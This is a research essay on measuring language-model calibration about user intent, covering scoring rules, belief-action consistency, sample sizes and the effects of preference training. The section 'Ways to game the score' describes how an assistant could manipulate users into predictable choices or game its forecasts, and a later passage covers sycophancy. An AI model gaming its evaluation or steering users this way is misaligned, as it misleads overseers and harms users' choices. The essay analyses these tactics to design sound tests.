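All of this assumes that the user wanted something definite when they wrote the request. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) argues that this is often false. In its example, a user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, finds the draft wrong without knowing why, and asks for "a unique tone". The assistant asks what kind of tone, and the user doesn't know. The user realizes that they want a restrained but still revealing essay only after seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant. If the model had initially given a 70% probability that the user wanted such an essay, it is hard to say what would have made that estimate right or wrong.

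Kim and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by giving each simulated user a tree of intents, built from a finished piece of writing. A user may start out wanting a poem with "an animal", then discover that they want a pet, and then a cat, as the assistant asks about these or includes them in drafts. The user can't express an intent before discovering it, but the tree already contains it, so a forecast about whether the user wants a cat has a correct answer from the start. Real people may not have such a tree. The researchers acknowledge that people can form an intent from what the assistant happens to show them, and can abandon it later.

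One reply is that a forecast needs only a defined event. If the user will see three drafts of the essay in random order and can keep one or reject them all, one of four outcomes will occur, whether or not the user has a preference today. Forecasting benchmarks already work this way. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns et al., 2025) takes questions from prediction markets, which set the rules for resolving them in advance, and records each model's probabilities before the outcome is known. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) generates about 52,000 questions from news articles and gives each question a source of truth, a date and a required answer format. An equivalent for intent would specify who chooses, from what options, by when, and what counts as a refusal.

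This reply makes the forecast scorable, but only for that event. A user might keep the funniest draft today and regret it after sending it. Forecasts of today's choice and of next week's satisfaction could both be well calibrated and still differ widely. Someone has to decide which event matters, because that can't be derived from a scoring rule. The options also have to be fixed before the forecast, because the user's choice depends on them.

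### Asking for probabilities over readings

Once the event is defined, the model can list the possible readings and give each a probability. For the question about Georgia's population, it might give 60% to the US state, 38% to the country and 2% to "none of these". Without the last option, the model would have to divide 100% among the listed readings, even if it suspected that the list was incomplete. The agent that thought the user wanted either more disk space or a tidier folder, and never considered an audit, could at least have given 10% to "none of these".

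The researcher has to include "none of these" as an explicit option, because token probabilities don't provide it automatically. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains that the probabilities a language model gives to a fixed list of options add up to at most one, and the remainder belongs to all other text. If "the state" gets 50% and "the country" 30%, the other 20% may be mostly different wordings of the same two readings, so it is not a 20% belief that the user meant something else.

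The readings must also be mutually exclusive if their probabilities are to add up to 100%. A user can want a summary that is both short and suitable for their boss, so those two wishes need separate yes-or-no forecasts. A list written by the experimenter can supply readings the model would have missed, while asking the model to write its own list tests whether it can produce them. A test could collect the model's list first and then present a standard one.

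### Do models act on the beliefs they state?

A list of well-calibrated probabilities would be of little use if the model ignored them when it acted. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a way to check this without knowing what the model is trying to achieve. They ask for a probability in one conversation and a decision about the same case in another, so that neither answer can influence the other. They then test two conditions:

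- Among cases with the same stated probability, the decision should carry no further information about the truth.
- As the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that make more sense if the event is true.

Suppose that in each of 100 requests, an agent states a 60% probability that the user wants files deleted. It deletes the files in 50 cases and asks first in the other 50. The user wanted the deletion in 40 of the cases where it went ahead and 20 of the cases where it asked. The stated 60% is calibrated, since 60 of the 100 users wanted the deletion. But the agent could evidently tell the two groups apart, so its stated probability left out something that affected its decision.

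Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks in which the model could diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. Most of the failures were modest. Knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of about 15% for Llama and 5% or 6% for the others. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed and one clearly failed. Passing both tests would not prove that a model reports its beliefs honestly, because a sophisticated enough model could misreport them consistently. It also would not show that the beliefs are calibrated, since a model can act consistently on a mistaken belief.

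Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied the same question by asking models for 16 different outputs about each case, including probabilities, bets, and decisions with specified penalties for mistakes. They used 500 cases from each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They inferred the single degree of belief that best explained a model's other answers. For the best models, one stated probability predicted the remaining answers over 90% as well as the inferred belief did. Weaker models were less consistent, and often required a higher probability before acting if the prompt described the action as a bet.

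These results make stated probabilities a reasonable starting point for strong models. But every case concerned a yes-or-no fact about a patient, a game or an experiment, rather than what a user wanted. In Qiu and colleagues' flight experiments, models recommended worse flights than their stated beliefs implied, which is a reason to repeat the check for user intent.

An agent that reasons at length might believe one thing in the conversation where it acts and another in a separate conversation where the researcher asks for its probabilities. When Smolin and Wilder restarted two models several times from the same text, roughly half of the variation in the probabilities the models stated for a case came from which line of reasoning they had followed. To avoid this mismatch, a researcher could copy the whole transcript just before the agent acts, ask for probabilities in one copy, and let the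 agent continue in the other.

### Scoring several readings at once

Take the request "Make this report shorter", and suppose that 60% of the people who send it want tighter wording, 30% want a one-paragraph summary, and 10% want whole sections removed. (The numbers are invented.) The Brier score extends to several readings by adding up the squared errors:

$$S = \sum_{k} (q_k - y_k)^2,$$

where $q_k$ is the model's probability for reading $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the reading the user meant and 0 for the others. The score runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. (With only two readings, it is twice the Brier score for a single answer.) The table compares a model that reports the true shares with an overconfident one.

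| What the user meant | Share of users | Score for reporting 60/30/10 | Score for reporting 90/8/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter wording | 60% | 0.260 | 0.017 |
| One-paragraph summary | 30% | 0.860 | 1.657 |
| Sections removed | 10% | 1.260 | 1.777 |
| Average over users | | 0.540 | 0.685 |

The overconfident model does better with most users, but loses so much on the others that its average is worse by 0.145. In general, if $p_k$ are the true shares, the expected score is

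$$\sum_k (q_k - p_k)^2 + \sum_k p_k(1-p_k).$$

Here the first term, the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities, is 0.30² + 0.22² + 0.08² = 0.145. The second term is 0.540 whatever probabilities the model reports. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same split for a model's confidence that it can answer a question.

A score of 0.540 is the best anyone could do on this request from the wording alone, while a perfect forecaster would score 0 on a clear request. Brier scores from different sets of requests are therefore hard to compare. But if two models forecast the same requests, the second term is the same for both, so the difference between their scores reflects only their errors.

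Scoring all the readings also reveals mistakes that checking only the top one would miss. A model that reported 60/10/30 would be right about how many users want tighter wording, so the ECE of its first choice would be zero. Its average Brier score would be 0.620, because it swaps the probabilities of the other two readings. The mistake would matter if the model offered its second choice as an alternative.

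The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the reading the user meant. Reporting 60/30/10 scores 0.898 on average and reporting 90/8/2 scores 1.212, so the honest report again gets the lower, and therefore better, score. The logarithmic score differs most from the Brier score when the model gives the correct reading a probability of zero. The Brier score is then at most 2, but the logarithmic score is infinite. An infinite penalty seems appropriate when a missed reading could lead to an irreversible deletion, but a single one would make the average infinite regardless of the other results. A researcher who uses this score should probably require a small minimum probability for every option, including "none of these".

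Some plausible measures don't reward honesty. Baan and colleagues measure error as half the sum of the absolute differences between a model's probabilities and the human shares. This works with 100 judgements per request, because the error is zero only when the two match. With one user's answer per request, the same formula would give an average error of 0.54 to a model that correctly reports a 60/30/10 split, but only 0.40 to one that claims to be certain of tighter wording, the 60% reading. A model trained on that score would learn to overstate its certainty.

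Chandak and colleagues let a model write its best guess freely, rather than choose from a list, and state a probability that the guess is right. They score it with the reward that Tan and colleagues studied, which is the Brier score with its sign reversed, plus one point for a right answer, so higher is better. In the example, guessing tighter wording with 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, and stating 90% earns 0.27. A second language model judges whether the guess and the answer mean the same thing. The researchers' two judge models agreed about 97% of the time and were at least 95% accurate in manual checks.

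Those answers were mostly names and places, one to three words long. Judging whether "make it punchier" matches "tighten the wording" is harder, and a judge that can see what the user meant may count too many guesses as matches. The judge could instead sort the model's guesses into a fixed set of meanings before anyone knows the user's answer. *Task-Aware Calibration* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) similarly maps sampled outputs to categories such as calling a tool or requesting more information. INTENT-SIM instead formed its groups from the simulated replies themselves.

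### Knowing the population and knowing the user

Suppose that among users who ask for a shorter report, 60% want tighter wording, 30% want a summary and 10% want sections removed. A model that gave those probabilities for every request would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not distinguish between users. If half the users have mentioned a word limit, and 90% of them want tighter wording, 8% a summary and 2% sections removed, then the shares for the other half must be 30%, 52% and 18% to produce the overall averages.

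A second model takes the word limit into account and reports the correct shares for each group. It is also perfectly calibrated, so it has the same ECE as the first. Its Brier score is 0.183 for the first group and 0.607 for the second, an average of 0.395 compared with 0.540. The gain of 0.145 equals the overconfident model's loss from reporting 90/8/2 for everyone. Those shares are correct for the first group, so reporting them only for that half of users improves the score.

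To test for this kind of knowledge, a researcher can compare the model with a simple baseline that always reports the population shares. If the model's Brier score is no better, its personalization isn't helping, even if it looks well calibrated. Researchers can also collect several answers from each person and hide some of them for the model to predict. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) describes a system in which a language model estimates in advance how each of many invented personas would answer each question in a survey. The system assigns a new user a probability of matching each persona and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule after every answer. It then forecasts the user's answers to questions it hasn't asked, and researchers can grade those forecasts with a proper scoring rule. The same design would work for requests, with a user's past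 choices of drafts or flights in place of survey answers.

Even this doesn't establish the true probability for one person on one occasion, because that person meant only one thing. Tomov and colleagues stress that calibration is a guarantee about averages over many cases and doesn't identify which individual decisions are right. A claim that a model is calibrated "for this user" can therefore only mean that it is calibrated across this user's requests, or across the requests of people who resemble them in ways the model can detect.

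### Types of request, stakes and regret

Good calibration on average can hide serious errors. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its interpretation of each of 200 requests, half about formatting and half about deleting files. It is right about 95% of the formatting requests and 65% of the deletions. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its expected calibration error is zero, but it is overconfident by 15 points on deletions, where mistakes do the most harm. Evaluations should therefore report results separately for reversible and irreversible actions. They should also distinguish requests with an ambiguous word from those that leave out a detail or depend on a preference that may have changed, because a model could be good at one kind and poor at another.

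Regret takes the stakes into account. It is the difference between the average payoff of the agent's action and that of the best available action, given how likely each reading was. The next table uses the earlier payoffs of +1 for acting on a correct reading, −3 for acting on a wrong one, and a penalty of 0.35 for asking. The third column is the squared error in the stated probability.

| True probability | Stated probability | Squared error | Action | Regret |
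|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.090 | Act | 0.85 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.040 | Ask | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.032 | Ask | 0.29 |
| 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.001 | Act | 0.04 |

The middle two rows have similar errors, but only one leads the agent to choose the wrong action. Regret is therefore a better measure of the harm miscalibration does in a particular application. It is a worse measure of the model's beliefs, because an agent that states 80% when it should state 60% gets a perfect score here but would choose the wrong action if asking became more burdensome.

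Tomov and colleagues turn this idea into a measure called Task Calibration Error. They compare the best decision according to the model's own probabilities with the best decision according to how often outcomes occur when the model gives those probabilities. The error is how much worse the first decision does than the second. One of their tests covers the decision to call a tool, request more information or abstain, which is close to the choice an agent faces when a request is unclear. Across their tasks, Task Calibration Error predicted how much a model's decisions would improve after recalibration, while ECE was mostly unrelated to the improvement.

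A test of intent could calculate regret twice, once for the action that the model's stated probabilities imply and once for the action it takes. If the first figure is high, the probabilities are wrong in ways that lead to worse actions. If only the second is high, the probabilities are adequate, but the model either doesn't act on them or weighs the payoffs differently from the test. Choosing the payoffs is difficult because users seldom say how much they would mind a wrong deletion or an unnecessary question. Reporting regret for several plausible sets of payoffs would show whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

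### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a researcher collects requests on which the model gave its reading about 80% confidence and wants to know whether it was right about 80% of the time. The observed accuracy over $n$ independent cases has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so an interval of plus or minus 10 points requires

$$n = 0.8 \times 0.2 \times \left(\frac{1.96}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 62.$$

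For one confidence group, an interval of plus or minus 5 points requires about 246 cases, and an interval of plus or minus 10 points requires about 62. A test with five groups, two levels of stakes and four types of request has 40 combinations, so it would need 2,480 cases at 62 each. It may need more requests if the model rarely uses some confidence levels. If a model states 80% on only one request in 20, a researcher needs about 1,240 requests to collect 62 cases at that level.

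The cases have to be independent, and requests from the same person usually aren't. If the model misjudges how formal somebody likes their emails, it will probably be wrong about all of them. If each user supplies ten requests and the correlation between results for the same user is 0.2, the number of requests needed grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, from 62 to about 174. Yang and colleagues could estimate a model's accuracy on a question by sampling 100 answers from it, which takes only computing time. Sampling 100 interpretations of one request gives a better estimate of the probabilities the model assigns to them, but there is still only one user's intent to compare them with. The expense of finding enough users may be one reason researchers have relied so heavily on simulations.

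### Ways to game the score

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster can't influence the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956 and that most later work relies on it. An assistant can often influence the outcome, because it writes the options and explains them to the user.

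Suppose the assistant has to forecast which of three shortened reports the user will keep. If it writes all three well, 60% of users keep the first, 30% the second and 10% the third, and an honest forecast gets an average Brier score of 0.540. If it writes two of them badly, so that the split becomes 90/8/2, an honest forecast scores 0.183, which is better. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated in both cases. The score improves because users have become more predictable, and many of them end up with a report they wouldn't otherwise have chosen.

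*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that affect what they predict. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run, and readers who see the forecast may withdraw their money. Any of three forecasts, 10%, 60% or 90%, would turn out to be accurate if published. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at 10% or 90%, so the forecaster would score better by pushing readers towards one of the extremes. The paper also proves that the report with the best expected score is generally not an accurate one. For events with two outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the inaccuracy as small as one likes, as long as the forecast's influence is limited. No rule can guarantee this for three or more outcomes, and a list of possible readings of a user's request will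 usually have at least three if it includes "none of these".

Chan (*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, 2022) found that ordinary proper scoring rules don't deter forecasters from manipulating the yes-or-no events they predict, and constructed a class of rules that does, in a model that also includes audits. For intent, it seems safer to remove the forecaster's influence on the user than to rely on a special scoring rule. The experimenter can record the forecast before the user sees anything, keep it hidden from the user, and have people or a separate system write the options. This isn't possible when a deployed assistant both makes the forecast and writes the reply. A developer could still leave the forecasting score out of the assistant's training, so that the score doesn't reward the assistant for making its users predictable.

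A model can also game the score without influencing anybody. If it writes its own list of readings, it can include one so broad that it nearly always fits, such as "the user wants a better report", and give it a probability of 99%. Fixing in advance how specific a reading must be would prevent this. If the model can choose which requests to forecast, it can skip the difficult ones, so it should have to forecast every request in the sample. And if it can question the user before giving any probabilities, its forecasts will score well because the user has supplied the answer. Recording one forecast before the question and another after it would separate the model's initial beliefs from what it learned by asking.

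## Does overconfidence from preference training carry over to intent?

Preference training often makes models overconfident about facts, although the effect varies with the model and with how researchers measure confidence. Whether this overconfidence carries over to intent depends on which of the proposed causes is responsible. Some encourage confident language on any subject, so they should affect calibration about both facts and intent. Others change how a model handles unclear requests, and could worsen calibration about intent even if factual calibration stayed the same.

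### Confident wording

Leng and colleagues found that reward models are biased towards high confidence ratings, and nothing about this bias is specific to facts. If a model learns that stating a confidence of 9 out of 10 gets a higher reward than stating 4, it should state 9 for its guess about which Georgia the user means, the country or the US state, as readily as for the population figure it gives. Its stated confidence about intent should then rise about as much as its stated confidence about facts, while the reading it considers most likely should stay the same.

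Human raters may penalize factual errors and misreadings of intent differently, though. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) estimated how much different types of error lower raters' overall scores, and found that factual errors had a comparatively small weight. One possible reason is that raters can't always tell when a confident statement is false. A rater who wrote the request can usually tell when a reply has misread it, so they would probably penalize a confident misreading more reliably.

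That protection depends on who does the rating. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) describes the Chatbot Arena dataset as containing votes by real users, while Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset comes from crowdworkers who chose replies as if they had written the requests. A rater standing in for the user has to guess the intent, just as the model does.

### Raters who judge a single reply

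A clarifying question is at a disadvantage when a rater compares two replies, because it helps only after the user answers. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) conjecture that this makes chatbots too reluctant to ask. They also point out that raters may infer different goals from a prompt than its real users have. The raters' distribution over readings, $P(d \mid q)$, can therefore differ from the users', and a model that learned the raters' distribution perfectly would then be miscalibrated about its users. Unclear prompts are common enough for this to matter. Using an AI classifier, they found that more than 23% of 600 queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, lacked critical information.

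Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, also suspect single-reply ratings, and propose that raters judge the completed conversation instead. Suppose five raters see the question about Georgia's population, and three of them mean the state. One reply gives the state's population and the other asks which Georgia the user means. If the raters see only these replies, the three will probably prefer the direct answer, which wins the majority vote. If they can answer the clarifying question and see the model's next reply, all five can get the figure they wanted. Asking then wins, even though nobody's beliefs about what people mean by "Georgia" have changed.

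Zhang, Knox and Choi used simulated raters to label replies in this way. They fine-tuned three base models on examples of clarifying questions and direct answers, then applied DPO with the new labels. The table shows how often each model asked a question on AmbigQA, and an F1 score for how well its answers matched what different users expected.

| Model | Asked before DPO | Asked after DPO | F1 before | F1 after |
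|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12% | 56% | 21.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 57% | 28.2 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 43% | 61% | 20.3 | 24.6 |

Preference training can therefore make models ask more, depending on the labels. But Llama 2's decisions about when to ask matched the annotators' ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often at random. Part of the mismatch arose because the training rewarded questions that improved the final answer, including some about requests that annotators considered clear. Still, such a small gain over random asking is weak evidence that the model learned which requests people find ambiguous. *It Depends* (2025) also used DPO on examples made to teach clarification, and the training changed the types of reply a model gave even when the request was clear.

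Neither of the papers that blame single-reply ratings shows that these ratings make models ask fewer questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi trained models with an ordinary single-reply reward model, but those models always asked a clarifying question, and they used the reward model only to rank such questions against one another. Herlihy and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually answered directly even when critical details were missing, but they had no pre-RLHF version to compare it with. They also found that, when prompted, it could recognize underspecified requests and ask good questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models, which recognized ambiguity but asked about no more than roughly 5% of ambiguous questions. This pattern would be expected if ratings change whether a model asks without changing what it believes about the user's intent.

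AI judges seem to share the suspected preference for answers over clarifying questions. In *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an AI judge scored replies to underspecified prompts out of 10. Replies that covered several readings averaged 8.48, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. A model trained on such scores might ask fewer questions but mention more readings, so asking less would be poor evidence that it is overconfident about intent.

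### A narrower range of outputs

Preference-trained models also tend to give less varied answers. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and counted how often all ten were similar enough to form one group. This happened on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3 14B and 28.5% for the post-trained version. In a chain of models built on Mistral 7B, the share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 4.0% after DPO. In another chain, Tulu 3, it never exceeded 0.5%, so the effect depends heavily on the training recipe. Liu ran compressed models and grouped answers by shared letters rather than meaning, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

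Methods such as INTENT-SIM, which estimate probabilities over readings from repeated samples, could miss much of the ambiguity in a model like this. Suppose 60% of a model's simulated users mean the state, and after preference training 95% do. The chance that all ten samples agree rises from under 1% to about 60%, and whenever they agree, the samples show no ambiguity. The model might still answer "60%" if asked what percentage of people mean the state. Liu found that uncertainty about individual tokens fell by only about a third between the base model and the DPO model in the Mistral chain.

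Concentration on one answer also affects calibration about facts and intent differently. On a clear factual question, a model that gives the correct answer more consistently becomes more accurate as well as more confident. But no model can identify the intended place in the Georgia question more than 60% of the time from the wording alone, so any confidence above 60% is too high.

### What preference data reveal about users

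Preference training could also improve a model's estimates of user intent. When someone asks for a shorter report and picks the draft with tighter wording over the one-paragraph summary, the choice is evidence of what they meant. Base models learn mostly from text that wasn't addressed to an assistant, so they may be poor at predicting what people who type such requests want. Training on thousands of these choices could correct that.

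Zhang, Wang and colleagues found this kind of information in two preference datasets with several raters per comparison. Raters disagreed substantively on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Underspecified prompts contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements the researchers sampled. For example, after the request "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one reply described the server in the first person and the other displayed a database prompt, both of which are reasonable readings of the request.

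Standard reward models lose much of this information. Developers often keep only the majority's choice, and the reward models in the study scored one reply above the other by about as much when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Using this score difference to tell the two cases apart gave AUROCs of 0.458 and 0.482 on the two datasets, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every rater's choice barely changed these results. Reward models that predicted a distribution of scores did better, reaching 0.615 and 0.648.

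Even a reward model that captured the disagreement perfectly could produce overconfidence. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the state's population and 40% the country's, and a model already gives the two figures in those proportions. A reward model that fits the raters exactly will score the figures $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ apart. RLHF usually includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model, and at the optimum the odds change by the same factor as in DPO:

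$$\text{new odds} = \frac{0.6}{0.4} \times e^{0.41/\beta} = 1.5 \times 1.5^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the state's share of the answers rises from 60% to 69%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it reaches 77%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it reaches 99%. The data accurately reflected how people divide, but the training objective rewards giving the popular answer more often. Liu cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that this kind of RLHF causes "preference collapse" even with a perfect reward model. The calculation applies to the answers the model gives, and the probabilities it states for each reading might not change as much.

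The information is also mainly about the typical user. A reward model's input doesn't identify who is asking, so unless the conversation contains a clue, the score is an average over everyone who might have written the same words.

Recent work on sycophancy is a reason not to assume what raters prefer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader to measure how strongly replies in three human preference datasets validated the user's claims. The preferred reply was more validating more often than it was less validating, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the most common result was that the two replies were equally validating.

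The preference for validation was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, as with accurate factual claims. In those cases, a model trained on the data learns something true about what people want. But for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so what a model learns depends on the raters and their instructions. Because the grader already has a category for clarifying questions, researchers could use it on the same datasets to test whether people prefer direct answers.

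Some of the pressure to agree comes from the prompt. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inserting a matching user profile just before the query raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points, without any further training. A deployed assistant that presumes too much about its user may therefore do so because of its context as well as its training.

### Comparisons before and after preference training

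In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared checkpoints from before and after preference training. They had models write the supporter's next message at each point in 100 emotional support conversations between people. GPT-4 then classified the messages, distinguishing clarifications, which check what the other person meant ("did you mean...?"), from follow-ups, which ask for more about something already understood.

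The researchers measured how often each model used these questions and whether it used them at the same points as the human supporter. Cohen's kappa measures this agreement, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The table shows the results for a Llama 7B model preference-trained on human feedback. The kappas in the human row come from a small separate test in which pairs of professionals independently wrote the next message.

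| Source of the messages | Clarification rate | Clarification kappa | Follow-up rate | Follow-up kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 3.1% | 0.48 | 27.9% | 0.36 |
| Base model | 3.0% | 0.14 | 15.6% | 0.18 |
| After SFT | 2.2% | 0.14 | 15.2% | 0.19 |
| After SFT and DPO | 2.1% | 0.05 | 11.2% | 0.12 |
| After SFT and PPO | 2.6% | 0.07 | 12.1% | 0.13 |

The clarification rate barely changed after DPO and rose slightly after PPO, but agreement with people about when to clarify fell by more than half. In a separate experiment with Mistral 7B, agreement also declined during DPO for both kinds of question, but showed no trend during SFT. Shaikh and colleagues looked for a cause in UltraFeedback, the dataset they used for that DPO run. Questions appeared in 13.8% of its preferred replies and 18.4% of its rejected ones. However, UltraFeedback's preferences are synthetic, so the difference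 doesn't show what human raters prefer.

The clarification result is based on very few messages. The conversations contain roughly 1,100 supporter messages, so a kappa of 0.14 corresponds to about five places where the model and the human both asked for clarification. After DPO or PPO, there were two or three. The decline in follow-up questions involves many more cases, but those questions are requests for further information, not signs of doubt about what was meant. The models also gave no probabilities. The experiment is therefore some evidence that preference training worsens the timing of questions, but little evidence about what the models believed users meant.

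Other evidence of overconfidence about intent doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. Cole and colleagues studied instruction tuning, the overconfident model in the flight task learned by imitation, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues varied only how long the same trained models reasoned. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) found that further SFT quickly taught instruction-tuned models when to seek clarification, so comparing a base model with a finished chat model would mix the effects of SFT with those of preference training.

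### A paired test

A better test would compare one model just before and just after preference training. It would pair questions where only the fact is uncertain with questions where only the user's meaning is uncertain. In the first question of a pair, the user might ask for the population of the US state of Georgia, and the model would assign probabilities to two figures and "none of these". In the second, the prompt would give the correct populations of the state and the country, the user would ask for the population of "Georgia", and the model would assign probabilities to the state, the country and "none of these". Real users would record what they meant before seeing any reply.

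Researchers should collect token probabilities and stated probabilities, sample repeated answers, and record whether the model asks a clarifying question when allowed to. If only stated confidence rises, the likely cause is a reward for confident wording. If the sampled answers become less varied but the stated probabilities don't change, the training has probably affected the model's outputs more than its beliefs. If the model asks less often and its probabilities stay the same, ratings of single replies are a more plausible cause.

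The following results are invented. The gap is average confidence minus accuracy.

| Questions | Confidence before | Accuracy before | Gap before | Confidence after | Accuracy after | Gap after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact uncertain | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Reading uncertain | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The gap grows by 0.12 on facts and 0.20 on intent, so intent worsens by 0.08 more. In this example, overconfidence does carry over, and something also affects intent in particular. (In relative terms, the gap grows fivefold on facts and only threefold on intent. The difference in points is more useful, because an agent's decision to act or ask depends on the probability itself.)

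If the gap on intent had also grown by 0.12, to 0.22, a general cause such as the reward for confident wording would be enough to explain the growth. Opposing effects could also produce equal growth if preference data improved the model's knowledge of users while the reward inflated its confidence, in which case accuracy on the readings would probably rise. If the gap had stayed at 0.10, overconfidence from preference training would not have carried over, and the gap would have to come from earlier training. Growth between 0 and 0.12 would suggest either partial transfer or a general effect partly offset by better information about users.

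If preference training increased overconfidence more about intent than about facts, that result alone would not identify the cause. To test whether single-reply ratings are responsible, researchers could train two copies of the model on the same prompts and replies, changing only the labels. One copy would learn from ratings of single replies and the other from ratings of completed conversations. If both copies assigned the same probabilities to the possible readings of a request but asked clarifying questions at different rates, the type of rating would have affected the decision to ask but not the estimate of what the user meant.

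Detecting a difference of 0.08 requires a large sample. If all four accuracies came from independent samples, a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.08 would require about 535 questions of each kind. Using the same questions before and after training reduces this number, because the model will answer many of them correctly both times or incorrectly both times.

### Remaining confounds

The two sets of questions might differ in difficulty. Suppose preference training multiplies the logarithms of the probabilities by 2.5, the reverse of Kadavath and colleagues' temperature adjustment. With two options, a probability of 95% rises by 5 points, 80% by 17 and 60% by 13. If the model was calibrated on both sets before training, its calibration would therefore worsen more on intent questions that started near 60% than on factual questions that started near 95%, even though the training applied the same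 change to both. Researchers should match the pairs by the model's confidence and accuracy from before preference training.

Prompt format can also distort the comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the chat template alone added to calibration error, so both checkpoints should be tested with the same format. Starting from the SFT checkpoint makes this easier, because it can already follow a chat prompt. Another control would be to continue SFT on only the preferred replies, for as many steps as the preference training. If this produced the same overconfidence, the cause would be the content of those replies rather than the comparison with the rejected ones.

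Finally, developers often train models by reinforcement learning on math or coding problems that software can check. Tan and colleagues note that rewarding only correctness can encourage guessing. Because the requests in this training are usually clear and asking the user a question may earn no reward, a model could learn to treat every request as clear even without training on human preferences. The final Tulu 3 model in Liu's comparison had gone through both DPO and this kind of training, so researchers need a checkpoint saved between the two to separate their effects.
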